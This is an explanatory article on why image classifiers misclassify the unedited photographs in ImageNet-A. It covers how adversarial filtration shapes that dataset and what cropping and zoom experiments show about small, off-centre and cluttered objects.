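# Why image classifiers fail on naturally occurring adversarial photographs

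## Image classifiers and the photographs that defeat them

An image classifier is a computer program that chooses, from a fixed list of categories, the one that best describes a photograph. Classifiers did so well on standard tests that by 2015 some researchers were calling them "superhuman". Yet they get some ordinary photographs wrong in ways that look absurd to a person. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a swimming American alligator, for which the classifier's answer changed erratically between video frames and included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. MIT Technology Review, in *A new set of images that fool AI could help make it more hacker proof*, reported that common systems labelled a squirrel from the same collection as a sea lion and a dragonfly as a manhole cover. Dan Hendrycks, who compiled the pictures, joked to the magazine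 about a dragonfly classified as guacamole, and added, "It's not too clear why the mistake is being made at all."

Natural adversarial photographs are unedited photographs that are clear to people, but that researchers collected because a classifier gets them wrong. The best-known collection, ImageNet-A, holds 7,500 of them.

### How a classifier arrives at an answer

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (the strengths of red, green and blue). Many classifiers first shrink the picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 150,000 numbers. A neural network then processes these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using adjustable weights, and passes the results to the next. A layer near the end produces a much shorter list, often one or two thousand numbers, called the picture's features. The final layer combines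 the features into one score per class.

The network learns its features during training rather than having them written by hand. It processes labelled pictures, a formula called the loss measures how far its scores are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss. After many rounds, the network has features that separate the classes. These features can draw on any cue, which is a property of an image that a model can use as evidence for a class, such as a shape, a texture or a background. Training can reinforce any cue that helps lower the loss, whichever kind it is. The label applies to the whole picture, so it doesn't mark which pixels show the alligator and which show the river.

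To turn scores into probabilities, classifiers use the softmax function. If $z_y$ is the score for class $y$, the probability of that class is

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over all the classes. The class with the highest probability is the answer, and that probability is the model's confidence. Take an invented case with only three classes, in which cliff scores 4, lynx 2 and alligator 1. Softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, and the answer is cliff. Now subtract ten from every score. The percentages stay exactly the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So a confidence of 84% means that cliff is well ahead of the other classes on the list. It does not mean that the picture looks much like a cliff.

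The probabilities must also add up to one, whatever the picture shows. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, points out that such a classifier must either pick one of its labels or have an extra class for "other". Standard classifiers have no such class, so they cannot abstain. This is probably one reason their errors are strange. If the alligator class scores low on a picture of grey-brown water with something rough in it, another class must score highest, possibly by a small margin. If three classes score 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, for example, their probabilities are 37%, 33% and 30%, and a slight change in the picture can reorder them. The alligator's erratic labels may come from such near-ties.

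### ImageNet and distribution shift

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used to train and compare most image classifiers in the 2010s. The usual version, ImageNet-1K, has over a million training pictures in 1,000 classes. Some classes are broad, such as guacamole, sundials and garbage trucks, while others separate similar dog breeds, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

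Researchers fit a model's weights on one part of the data, the training set, and measure its performance on pictures they have held back, the test set. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring class is the labelled one. A good test score is a guide to performance elsewhere only under the standard assumption, given by Basart, that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution. This means the new pictures have to be of the same kinds as the old ones, in about the same proportions. Any case in which they are not is called distribution shift.

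Hendrycks and colleagues estimated how far ImageNet-A departs from ImageNet using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares two sets of images by the statistics of the features that a neural network computes from them. A value near zero means that the sets are alike. The distance is about 0.99 between two held-out portions of ImageNet, the validation set and the test set, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set. The measure doesn't show how the images differ. Part of the difference may come from ImageNet itself, because its test pictures tend to be simple, clear close-ups, as the paper notes from earlier work by Benjamin Recht and others.

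### Families of model

Most of the classifiers that researchers first tried on these photographs are convolutional networks. These networks use filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and give a high output wherever the patch beneath them matches a certain pattern. Between rounds of filtering, the network applies a simple non-linear function and pools neighbouring values, which shrinks the grid of outputs. The first filters therefore respond to small features, such as edges and spots of colour, and later ones to patterns that cover more of the picture. AlexNet, from 2012, is an early example. ResNet is the most widely used family, and the number in a name like ResNet-50 is the number of layers. DenseNet-121 is a related design.

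A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into non-overlapping square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for the patch's position. Its layers then let every patch draw on information from every other patch, whereas an early convolutional layer can combine only nearby parts of the picture. In a model name such as ViT-B/32, B stands for the base size (L would mean large) and 32 is the width of each patch in pixels.

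CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, is a way of training more than a shape of network. It has two parts, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a piece of text. In training, CLIP processes large batches of images from the web with their captions, and the loss rewards it for giving each image a list close to that of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. The result can classify pictures without any training on a labelled set, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short description for each class, such as "an image of a lynx", and the model picks the description closest to the image. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, a 2026 paper, writes this out as

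$$p_y = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_y/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}_j/\tau)}$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the image's list of numbers, $\mathbf{w}_y$ is that of the description of class $y$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the probabilities favour the closest match. This is softmax again, with similarity to a description in place of the score. CLIP, too, has to choose from the list that it gets.

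CLIP is a pretrained model, meaning that it first learns from a very large collection of data and researchers then apply it to a narrower task. Researchers often fine-tune such a model, which means continuing its training on the new task's data. A linear probe takes less computation because it leaves the network unchanged and trains only a single new layer on top of its features. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field moved within about a decade from convolutional networks pretrained on ImageNet's million or so images to transformers pretrained on billions of images from the web. Most of what researchers know about natural adversarial photographs comes from the convolutional networks, although the high scores of recent years come from the transformers.

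### ImageNet-A

An adversarial example is usually a picture that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, and are adversarial only because the collectors kept ones that ResNet-50 classifiers had misclassified. MIT Technology Review traces the idea to a criticism by researchers at Google Brain and Princeton, who argued that a real attacker would be more likely to use a completely different photograph than to add a carefully computed noise pattern to an existing one.

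The pictures came from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, where users tag or identify what they have photographed. They cover 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose those classes so that confusing any two would be a serious error, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than a minor one, like mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They also left out classes that overlap, such as bee, bee house and honeycomb, and classes that often serve as a backdrop, such as valley. Graduate students memorised the class list and checked the pictures by eye, so that each would be clear and show only one of the classes.

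Standard classifiers usually reach 90% accuracy or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the 200 classes in ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-A itself, DenseNet-121 scored 2.16%, although it was not used to choose the pictures. Random guessing would give 0.5%. AlexNet scored 1.77%, and the much deeper ResNet-152 scored 6.05%. The best model in the paper, a vision transformer called DeiT-base, scored 28.2%.

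The paper estimates that people are about 90% accurate. The estimate is for the group's own graduate students, so it probably describes practised labellers who knew the list of classes. People seeing the 200 class names for the first time might well do worse, particularly on the insects. Still, the gap between 90% and 2% is far too wide for bad labels or blurred pictures to explain much of it.

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several kinds of failure. A network may overgeneralise a concept, labelling metal objects "sundial", thin lines that radiate from a point "harvestman" (a long-legged relative of spiders), and bicycles or even circles "tricycle". It may also rely too much on colour and texture, which they illustrated with dragonflies. Networks can also associate a class with background elements, such as wood for nails, snow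 for shovels, hummingbird feeders for hummingbirds, dumpsters for garbage trucks, and leaf-covered branches for the white-headed capuchin monkey. Predictions can also vary erratically from frame to frame, as with the swimming alligator.

"Natural Adversarial Examples" identifies these kinds of failure by inspecting photographs and, for some of them, heatmaps, which colour the regions of an image that push the predicted class up or down. It does not count how many of the 7,500 photographs belong to each kind, or test whether changing the snow or leaves in a picture changes the classifier's answer. The kinds also overlap. When a classifier labels a picture full of leaves as a capuchin, it may be responding to the leaves as a place where capuchins live or to their texture, and looking at the picture cannot settle which.

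Accuracy has since risen greatly. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *MoE-ViE* that their largest model, a CLIP-style vision transformer from Meta that was not trained on ImageNet-A itself, scores 93.2% on ImageNet-A. Two other models pretrained on images and text, the largest Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2, score 92.6% and 90.5%. The figures from 2019 to 2021 therefore describe an earlier generation of models. But some models trained the new way still have the weakness. In the same paper, a small model, ViT-B/32, scored 67.5% on ImageNet's ordinary validation pictures but only 27.8% on ImageNet-A, after training on 12.8 billion samples of images with text. A larger model with finer patches, trained on the same number of samples, scored 79.7% on the validation pictures and 72.4% on ImageNet-A.

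Hendrycks and colleagues draw on two competing general explanations for the errors. The first is that classifiers take shortcuts. They rely on cues that often appear with a class in the training pictures but don't define it, such as green pasture for cows, and they fail when those cues are missing or point to another class. The second is that the photographs come from the long tail, the many unusual subtypes, poses and settings that each appear so rarely in the training data that a model has had little chance to learn them. A cow on a beach would be hard under either explanation, because the pasture is missing and the scene is rare.

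## How choosing images by their errors limits what they show

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A by adversarial filtration, discarding every candidate image that a chosen model classified correctly. This makes some properties more common in the set and others less common, partly for reasons unrelated to why classifiers fail. Counting how many of the photographs lack a usual cue and how many show a rare scene would therefore not settle which explanation is right.

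### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

ImageNet's own test set was too small to use, because filtering would have left some classes with no pictures. The collectors instead downloaded pictures from DuckDuckGo, Flickr and iNaturalist. These had only weak labels, meaning whatever users of the sites had typed.

Two ResNet-50 networks then classified every picture. Both had learned all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One had extra training on the chosen 200, while the other ignored its scores for the remaining 800. The networks processed ten crops of each picture, normally the four corners, the centre and a mirror image of each. The collectors discarded a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.

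Some confusions (pairs of a true class and a wrong answer) turned up far more often than others, such as Persian cat and lynx. The collectors wanted variety, so they let each confusion onto a shortlist at most 15 times. Graduate students then chose the final pictures from the shortlist by hand. For dragonflies, the numbers fell as follows:

| Stage | Pictures left | Share of previous stage | Share of all downloaded |
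|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 | – | 100% |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| After the cap on confusions | 1,452 | 16.3% | 1.8% |
| After choice by hand | 80 | 5.5% | 0.1% |

About one downloaded dragonfly in a thousand reached the finished set. With more time, the students could have picked hundreds more from the shortlist.

### What each step changes

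The choice of classes affects which errors a dataset shows, even before any images are filtered. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) reports a five-person panel's review of every apparent mistake that a large vision transformer made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images. Of the 378 confirmed mistakes, 64.0% were fine-grained, meaning that the model confused two similar kinds of thing, such as two dog breeds. Another 14.3% involved an object that resembles an ImageNet class but isn't on the list, like a chinchilla labelled "hamster". The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious correlations, such as "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no computer, and 7.9% to atypical examples of a class. ImageNet-A leaves out near-identical classes by design. Removing both kinds of look-alike error from the panel's list would raise the share of spurious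 correlations from 14% to 64%, with no change in the model.

Hendrycks and colleagues also left out rare classes, such as snow leopard, and classes that have changed a lot since 2012, such as iPod. ImageNet-A can therefore show how classifiers perform on unusual members of common classes, but not on rare classes.

Weak labels cause a different problem, because a wrong tag looks like a classifier error. If 2% of tags are wrong and a network errs on 10% of the correctly tagged pictures, then out of 1,000 pictures the filter keeps 20 with wrong tags and 98 real errors. The share of bad labels rises from 2% to 17%. When Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed 676 apparent mistakes, they found that 298 (44%) were correct answers, unclear cases or faulty labels. Choosing by hand protects ImageNet-A from much of this. But the students were also looking for clear, high-quality pictures, so blurred and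 dark ones are probably rarer in ImageNet-A than among errors in general.

The ten crops and the 15% limit remove near misses. If a network gets a dragonfly right when the frame moves a little, or ranks dragonfly a close second, the filter removes the picture. The crops are all the same size, so they do little for objects that are too small, a problem that zoom experiments test. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that filtration for language tests usually drops only the easiest examples, whereas theirs keeps only the hardest. Their filter therefore leaves out errors of medium difficulty, which may have a different mix of causes.

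Of the selection steps, the cap of 15 pictures per confusion most distorts any estimate of how common a cause of error is. It removed 7,473 of the 8,925 dragonflies that had passed the filter, or 84%. If the networks had labelled 2,000 dragonflies as manhole covers and 15 as guacamole, each confusion would get 15 places on the shortlist. Because of the cap, the 1,452 dragonflies that remained must have received at least 97 of the 199 possible wrong labels, so the errors must have been very scattered. But the shortlist doesn't show how often each one occurred.

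### Hard images and unlucky ones

The model used to filter images errs on some because they are hard and on others by chance. Suppose, in an invented set of 1,000 images, that every model has a 0.9 probability of error on each of 100 hard images and a 0.05 probability on each of the other 900, and that models err independently on any given image. The filtering model errs on about 90 hard images and 45 easy ones, so the filtered set contains 135 images. A second, equally accurate model errs on about 81 of those 90 hard images and 2 of those 45 easy ones. Its error rate is about 62% on the filtered set, compared with 13.5% on the original 1,000.

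The second model is no worse than before. The filter has raised the share of hard images from 10% to 67%. More generally, let $q$ be the chance that a model errs on a particular image. The second model's expected error rate on the filtered set is

$$\frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = \bar q + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(q)}{\bar q}$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$ over the original images and $\operatorname{Var}(q)$ is its variance, which measures how much difficulty differs from image to image. In the example this is 0.135 + 0.065/0.135, or about 0.62. If every image were equally hard, the variance would be zero and the second model would err on only 13.5% of the filtered images. If 135 images defeated every model and the other 865 defeated none, it would err on all of them. The models have the same ordinary accuracy, 86.5%, in all of these cases. What differs is how far they find the same images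 hard.

Chance can bias a test set even when nobody selects images by model errors. Recht and colleagues built ImageNet-v2, a second test set for ImageNet, by matching new pictures to old ones on the share of crowd workers who accepted the label. With about ten workers per picture, that share is noisy. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compare the problem to flipping many fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The kept coins look rigged until someone flips them again. After the team took new measurements and corrected for this effect, the accuracy drop from ImageNet to ImageNet-v2 shrank from 11.7% to 3.6%.

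In ImageNet-A, though, luck seems to play only a small part. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it reached 2.17% accuracy. In *ImageNet-Hard* (2023), Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues report 0.21% and 0.00% for two ready-made ResNet-50s, which are probably the same as the filtering networks or close to them. So a fresh network recovers only about two points. In the invented example it would have scored 38%, so the example understates the shared difficulty, the strictness of the filter, or both. A stricter filter in the example, requiring two independent models to err, would cut the kept images from 135 to 83 and raise a third model's error rate to 88%.

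There is also direct evidence that models find the same ordinary pictures difficult. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, 2021) reports that a range of convolutional networks all classified the same 46.0% of ImageNet's validation images correctly and the same 11.5% incorrectly. Whether models of quite different designs fail on the same photographs is a separate question.

### The bend at ResNet-50's level

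Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, plotted many models' accuracy on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The plot bends sharply, at what they call a knee, around the level of ResNet-50. Models below that level score close to chance. Above it, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet goes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-v2, by contrast, the standard models lie almost exactly on one straight line once the axes are suitably rescaled.

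A very simple model produces such a bend. Suppose that images have one fixed order from easy to hard, and that each classifier gets everything right up to its own level. A filtering model with accuracy $a_0$ removes everything up to $a_0$. A weaker model then gets nothing right on what remains, while a stronger one with accuracy $a$ scores

$$\frac{a-a_0}{1-a_0}$$

If the filtering model's accuracy is 90%, a 91% model scores 10% on the filtered set and a 95% model scores 50%. Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the unfiltered set therefore adds ten points on the filtered set, which is close to what Taori and colleagues measured. The match may be partly luck, since ImageNet-A's pictures come from different sources and real models don't all find the same images hard in exactly the same order.

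Some of the near-zero scores of 2019 and some of the climb above 90% since then are therefore to be expected from any set filtered this way. Taori and colleagues compare this to SWAG, a filtered language test of common sense. When researchers released it, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, offer a theory of when the straight line should hold. In their mathematical model, a classifier separates two clouds of data points and a shift $\Delta$ moves the clouds. If $\hat\theta$ is the direction, of length one, along which the classifier tells the clouds apart, then

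$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\hat\theta\cdot\Delta$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ rescales accuracies using the bell curve, and $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are the same for every classifier. Only the last term can move a classifier off the line. In 100,000 dimensions, a random shift of length one typically overlaps with $\hat\theta$ by about 0.003, so the term almost vanishes. Miller and colleagues then simulated a shift only 3% as long but aimed directly against one classifier. The classifiers no longer fell on a line, and the targeted one deviated most. ResNet-50's role in ImageNet-A is analogous to that of the targeted classifier, although filtration selects pictures rather than shifting them.

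Only one kind of model filtered the images in ImageNet-A, so the dataset can't show which images another kind would have kept. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 18 filtering models on language tasks, using a somewhat different filtering procedure. Stronger filters generally lowered every model's score. But the ranking of models changed with the filter, and a model usually fell several places when the filter used the same pretrained model. On the two tasks with records of disagreement about labels, stronger filters also kept more of the disputed examples.

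### Other ways to collect hard images

Researchers can collect test pictures without looking at model errors, as with ImageNet-v2 and ObjectNet, whose makers controlled viewpoint and background. Such sets also contain easy pictures, so they are better for measuring how often models fail, but they yield fewer striking failures. Vasudevan and colleagues instead built ImageNet-M from 68 pictures that top models got obviously wrong. With so few pictures, people can check every label carefully, but researchers can't learn much about how common each cause of failure is.

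ImageNet-Hard is a larger set, filtered with a stronger model. Taesiri and colleagues resized each candidate image to 36 scales and cropped each at nine positions, which gives 324 versions. They kept the image only if the CLIP model ViT-L/14 misclassified every version. The candidates came from existing test sets, including ImageNet-A, ImageNet-v2 and ObjectNet. Many were not natural photographs but sketches, artistic renditions and pictures with added noise or fog. This left 13,925 images. The team removed 295 that were plainly unusable, 2,280 after students reviewed doubtful labels, and 370 from overlapping classes such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They estimate that 14.7% of the final 10,980 still have label problems. CLIP ViT-L/14 scores 1.86% on the set, while the best model they tested scores 39.00%. ResNet-50 scores 14.74%, although CLIP beats it by 71 points on ImageNet-A. Of these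 two sets, CLIP and ResNet-50 each do worse on the one that was filtered using that model or a similar one.

### Comparing with ordinary images and ordinary errors

Suppose that 60% of the dragonflies in ImageNet-A sit among leaves. Whether leaves are a plausible cause of the errors depends on how common they are in dragonfly pictures generally. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{error})}{P(\text{leaves})} = \frac{P(\text{error}\mid\text{leaves})}{P(\text{error})}$$

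Suppose 60% of the dragonfly pictures that a classifier gets wrong have leaves in them. If 60% of all dragonfly pictures have leaves, errors are no more likely with leaves than without. If only 20% do, the classifier misclassifies pictures with leaves three times as often as the average dragonfly picture.

A claim that most ImageNet-A images contain some property therefore means little without the property's rate among ordinary images and among ordinary errors. If leaves appear in 60% of everyday dragonfly errors as well, they may help explain misclassification in general, but not what sets natural adversarial photographs apart. The ordinary errors must also be of a comparable kind. For a set without look-alike classes, the appropriate baseline for spurious correlations is closer to 64% than to the 14% that Vasudevan and colleagues found among all errors.

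The source of the ordinary images also matters. People who post to iNaturalist mostly photograph wildlife outdoors, so its dragonflies may have more leaves around them than ImageNet's do, whether or not a classifier gets them wrong. The fairest comparison would be with the 72,488 dragonflies that the ResNet-50 filter discarded, because they came from the same site with the same kind of label. Even a large difference between the groups would show only a correlation between leaves and errors. To test whether the leaves cause the errors, researchers would have to change the leaves, keep the dragonfly the same, and run the classifier again.

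## Small, off-centre and cluttered objects

Cropping a photograph is the simplest way to change an object's surroundings while keeping the object. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a photograph of a lynx on a wooden bridge that a network labelled "park bench". The error is a localisation failure if the network would label the animal correctly in a picture cropped to it, and a recognition failure if the network would still be wrong.

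Cropping the photograph removes the bridge but also enlarges the lynx, because the classifier resizes every image to a fixed number of pixels.

### Why small objects are harder

A ResNet-50 reduces a 224 by 224 picture to a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each with its own list of features, and then averages the 49 lists. The final layer is a weighted sum, so each class score is an average as well:

$$z_y = b_y + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49}\mathbf{w}_y\cdot\mathbf{f}_i$$

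Here $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the list of features at position $i$, and $\mathbf{w}_y$ and $b_y$ are the weights and a constant for class $y$. Suppose that a lynx covers 3 positions, which each contribute 20 to the lynx sum, while the other 46 each contribute 2 to the park bench sum. Ignoring the constants, lynx scores 60/49, or 1.2, and park bench scores 92/49, or 1.9. If a crop makes the lynx cover 25 positions, lynx scores 10.2 and park bench 1.0. (Real positions draw on overlapping parts of the picture, so the division is never this clean.)

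A small object also loses detail when the classifier shrinks the photograph. Cropping the photograph first helps with this too, as long as the original file has a higher resolution than the classifier's input.

Diffusion classifiers work quite differently but can also favour whatever covers the most area. A diffusion classifier uses an image generator and picks the description that lets the generator reconstruct the picture with the least total error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) explains that larger regions contribute more to that total. In its tests, the diffusion classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 59% when object size and word order gave conflicting cues. The accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell from almost 100% to 77%.

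In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) tested size and position separately on ordinary ImageNet pictures. They cut out the box around the labelled object, used software to fill the hole with plausible background, and pasted the box back at one of three sizes, in the centre or in the top right corner. They also fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures made this way, with equal numbers of each kind. Before fine-tuning, the network scored 80.2% on the unedited photographs.

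| Object's share of the frame | Centre | Corner | Centre, after fine-tuning | Corner, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 77.2% | 77.1% |
| 9/64 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| 1/16 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 62.3% | 60.8% |

An object's size affects accuracy much more than its position. Shrinking a central object from a quarter of the frame to a sixteenth lowered accuracy by 27 points, while moving it to the corner lowered accuracy by between 2 and 9. After fine-tuning, shrinking the object lowered accuracy by 15 points, and moving it to the corner had almost no effect. Some of the original difficulty therefore probably came from a lack of training on small objects. But pasted boxes can have visible edges, and the fine-tuned network may have partly learned to detect those.

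The drop is smaller on unedited pictures. In *ASAP*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) sorted ImageNet's validation pictures into ten equal groups by how much of the frame lay outside the labelled objects' boxes. DeiT-Base scored about 85% on the middle groups and 69% on the group with the most background. The groups presumably also differ in their mix of classes, so object size may not explain the whole drop. When the background patches were merged into one about two-thirds of the way through the network, accuracy on the group with the most background rose by only half a point, which could be chance. By then the network may already have mixed background information into the object's patches.

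### How ImageNet-A differs

Li and colleagues noticed that ImageNet-A often has smaller objects and more cluttered, unusual backgrounds than ImageNet. They later had volunteers draw a box around each object. For 41% of the objects, the box's longest side is less than a quarter as long as the frame's, so the object covers under a sixteenth of the frame's area. In ImageNet, the labelled objects fill about half of the frame on average, according to Fatima and colleagues.

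Taesiri and colleagues measured the clutter by running an object detector with a vocabulary of 1,203 object names on ImageNet-A and on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. The detector found more objects per picture in ImageNet-A.

Li and colleagues also drew heatmaps for a ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, on 100 randomly chosen ImageNet-A photographs. The network classified 6 correctly. In about 70% of the errors, judging by eye, the region that supported the wrong answer did not overlap the object. The network labelled one stingray a "volcano" with 88% confidence, and the heatmap covered the surroundings.

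Recognition failure would produce the same heatmaps as localisation failure. A network that could not recognise a lynx at any size would still have to pick a class, and it would base that choice on something in the photograph, such as the planks of the bridge. Cropping the photograph to the lynx separates the two cases, because a network that had only failed to locate the animal should then classify it correctly.

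### Resolution, boxes and automatic cropping

An object detector proposes rectangles that may contain objects and classifies what is in each. Li and colleagues built detectors on several standard networks and labelled each photograph with the class of its highest-confidence rectangle. The detectors worked at 800 by 600 pixels, so the team also tested ordinary classifiers at that resolution.

Higher resolution alone raised accuracy only slightly, from 0% to 3.91% for ResNet-50 and from 5.85% to 7.43% for ResNeXt-101. These gains may be partly due to the ten extra rounds of training that the high-resolution classifiers received. The detectors did considerably better, reaching 10.23% with ResNet-50 and 22.31% with ResNeXt-101.

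Not all of that improvement can be credited to cropping. Unlike the classifiers, the detectors had trained on pictures with boxes around the objects. They were also specialists, trained on only the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

The experiment with EfficientNet-B7, a stronger convolutional network, comes closer to isolating the effect of cropping. The team lacked the resources to train a detector on it, so the ResNeXt-101 detector proposed 20 rectangles per photograph and an unchanged EfficientNet-B7 classified each one. Its most confident answer counted as the prediction. Accuracy rose from 38.09% to 45.74%. Box supervision influenced which rectangles EfficientNet-B7 received but could not have improved its features, so the gain of about 8 points came from automatic cropping.

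### Cropping by hand

Automatically drawn boxes are often wrong, so boxes drawn by ten volunteers give a better test. The volunteers first removed 127 photographs that showed several classes of object or that they could not recognise even with the label. The last column below uses a target of 90%, which is Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate of human accuracy.

| Network | Full photograph | Hand crop | Gain in points | Share of the gap to 90% closed |
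|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 25.17% | 25.2 | 28% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.85% | 34.80% | 29.0 | 34% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 49.29% | 11.2 | 22% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.73% | 59.63% | 14.9 | 33% |

(AdvProp is a training method that adds artificially altered pictures.)

ResNet-50 scores zero on the full photographs because the filter kept only those it misclassified, so almost any change to them could only raise its score. ResNeXt-101 played no part in the filtering and gained slightly more than ResNet-50, which suggests that the improvement from cropping is mostly real. The EfficientNet figures are a little harder to compare because those networks received smaller inputs for the crops than for the full photographs, to limit how much the objects were enlarged.

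Li and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of removing background from that of enlarging the object. They scaled each photograph to 224 by 224, measured the object, and gave ResNet-50 a crop of roughly that size, sometimes as small as 14 pixels across. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% when they enlarged every crop to 224. They attribute the first 17 points mainly to the reduced background and the other 8 mainly to the larger object. This split is rough, because the filter had artificially set the starting accuracy at zero and the network had never trained on such tiny inputs. The experiment also doesn't show whether the background caused errors through its content or only by taking up space.

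The breakdown by object size is more informative than the average:

| Longest side of the object, as a share of the frame | Photographs | Crop at original size | Crop at double size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1/2 | 2,140 | 11.9% | 13.8% |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 2,213 | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| 1/8 to 1/4 | 2,034 | 19.7% | 37.6% |
| 1/16 to 1/8 | 868 | 7.6% | 27.5% |
| Under 1/16 | 118 | 0.8% | 6.8% |

Enlargement helps a great deal with small objects. But in 29% of the photographs the object already spans more than half the frame, and on those ResNet-50 failed about 86% of the time even with a crop at double size. That makes sense if the filter kept large objects only when something other than framing made them hard to classify.

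### People and models on well-framed photographs

To study the remaining errors, Li and colleagues made a set called ImageNet-A-Plus. They dropped the photographs with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised when cropped. They then cropped the rest so that each object filled the share of the frame typical of its class in ImageNet, such as 12% for a volleyball and 68% for a red fox. The final set has 3,286 photographs.

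The trimming raised ResNeXt-101's accuracy on these photographs from 5.23% to 13.39%, and that of EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp from 35.48% to 49.57%. For comparison, the team trained four young adults on three examples of each class. Two failed to reach 90% on ordinary ImageNet pictures and dropped out. The other two classified 600 photographs from ImageNet-A-Plus and scored 79.5% and 76.7%.

Two people are a very small sample, but the gap of 27 to 30 points is large, and small objects cannot explain it. Both participants got 47 of the 600 photographs wrong, and the networks also did worse on the photographs that the participants found difficult. Because the team filtered the set a second time with ResNet-50, its scores can't be used to estimate how common recognition failures are in ImageNet-A as a whole.

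### Zooming to the centre

A hand-drawn box shows where the object is, which is information a classifier doesn't normally have. Taesiri and colleagues got a good part of the same benefit by enlarging each ImageNet-A photograph and keeping the middle, without checking what was there. This raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%.

Zooming in on the centre works because the objects in ImageNet-A are small but usually near the middle. Of the nine zoom positions tested, the centre did best. The worst position was about 25 points behind it on ImageNet-A, but at most 5 points behind on ImageNet. The gap is smaller on ImageNet because its objects, though also mostly central, are so large that a crop taken near the edge still contains part of them.

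Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and the filter for ImageNet-A has probably strengthened this pattern. Its ten crops normally included the four corners, so ResNet-50 had a good chance of recognising an object there, which would rule the photograph out. But no crop enlarged a small object in the middle. Being off-centre is therefore the least important of the three problems for this dataset. A model could also have its own centre bias, which would tend to help on ImageNet-A. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) examines this possibility and compares it with people's habit of looking at the middle of a scene first.

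Taesiri and colleagues' other results make it unlikely that the improvement comes simply from giving the network another try. They ran ResNet-50 on many crops of each photograph and kept its most confident answer. It scored 16.11% with enlarged crops, 3.04% with crops at the normal scale and 2.79% with shrunken ones. Re-cropping therefore adds about 3 points, and enlargement adds about 13 more. They had chosen the zooms using ImageNet, so they had not tuned them to ImageNet-A.

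### The "optimal zoom" argument

Taesiri and colleagues also argue that progress in image classification may largely have been progress in zooming to the right place. They applied all 324 of their zoom settings to each photograph and counted it as correctly classified if the network got it right with at least one setting. By this measure, ResNet-50 scores 66.68% on ImageNet-A, and even AlexNet scores 42.23%.

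But 324 tries is a lot when there are only 200 classes. If a program guesses at random, independently each time, its chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^N$$

which is about 80% for 324 tries. (The paper gives 100%, because it adds up the chances of the separate tries.) ResNet-50 does worse than that. This doesn't make it worse than a random guesser, since its answers on overlapping crops are often the same, and a program that repeated one guess 324 times would succeed only 0.5% of the time. It does mean that 66.68% is no evidence that the network recognised the object in two-thirds of the photographs.

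The result for 36 tries is stronger, because ResNet-50 scores 55.68% while random guessing would give about 16.5%. The researchers picked those 36 zooms after seeing which ones worked on the same photographs, but this can't account for much of the difference, since picking the best 36 from 324 sets of random guesses would raise 16.5% only to about 21%.

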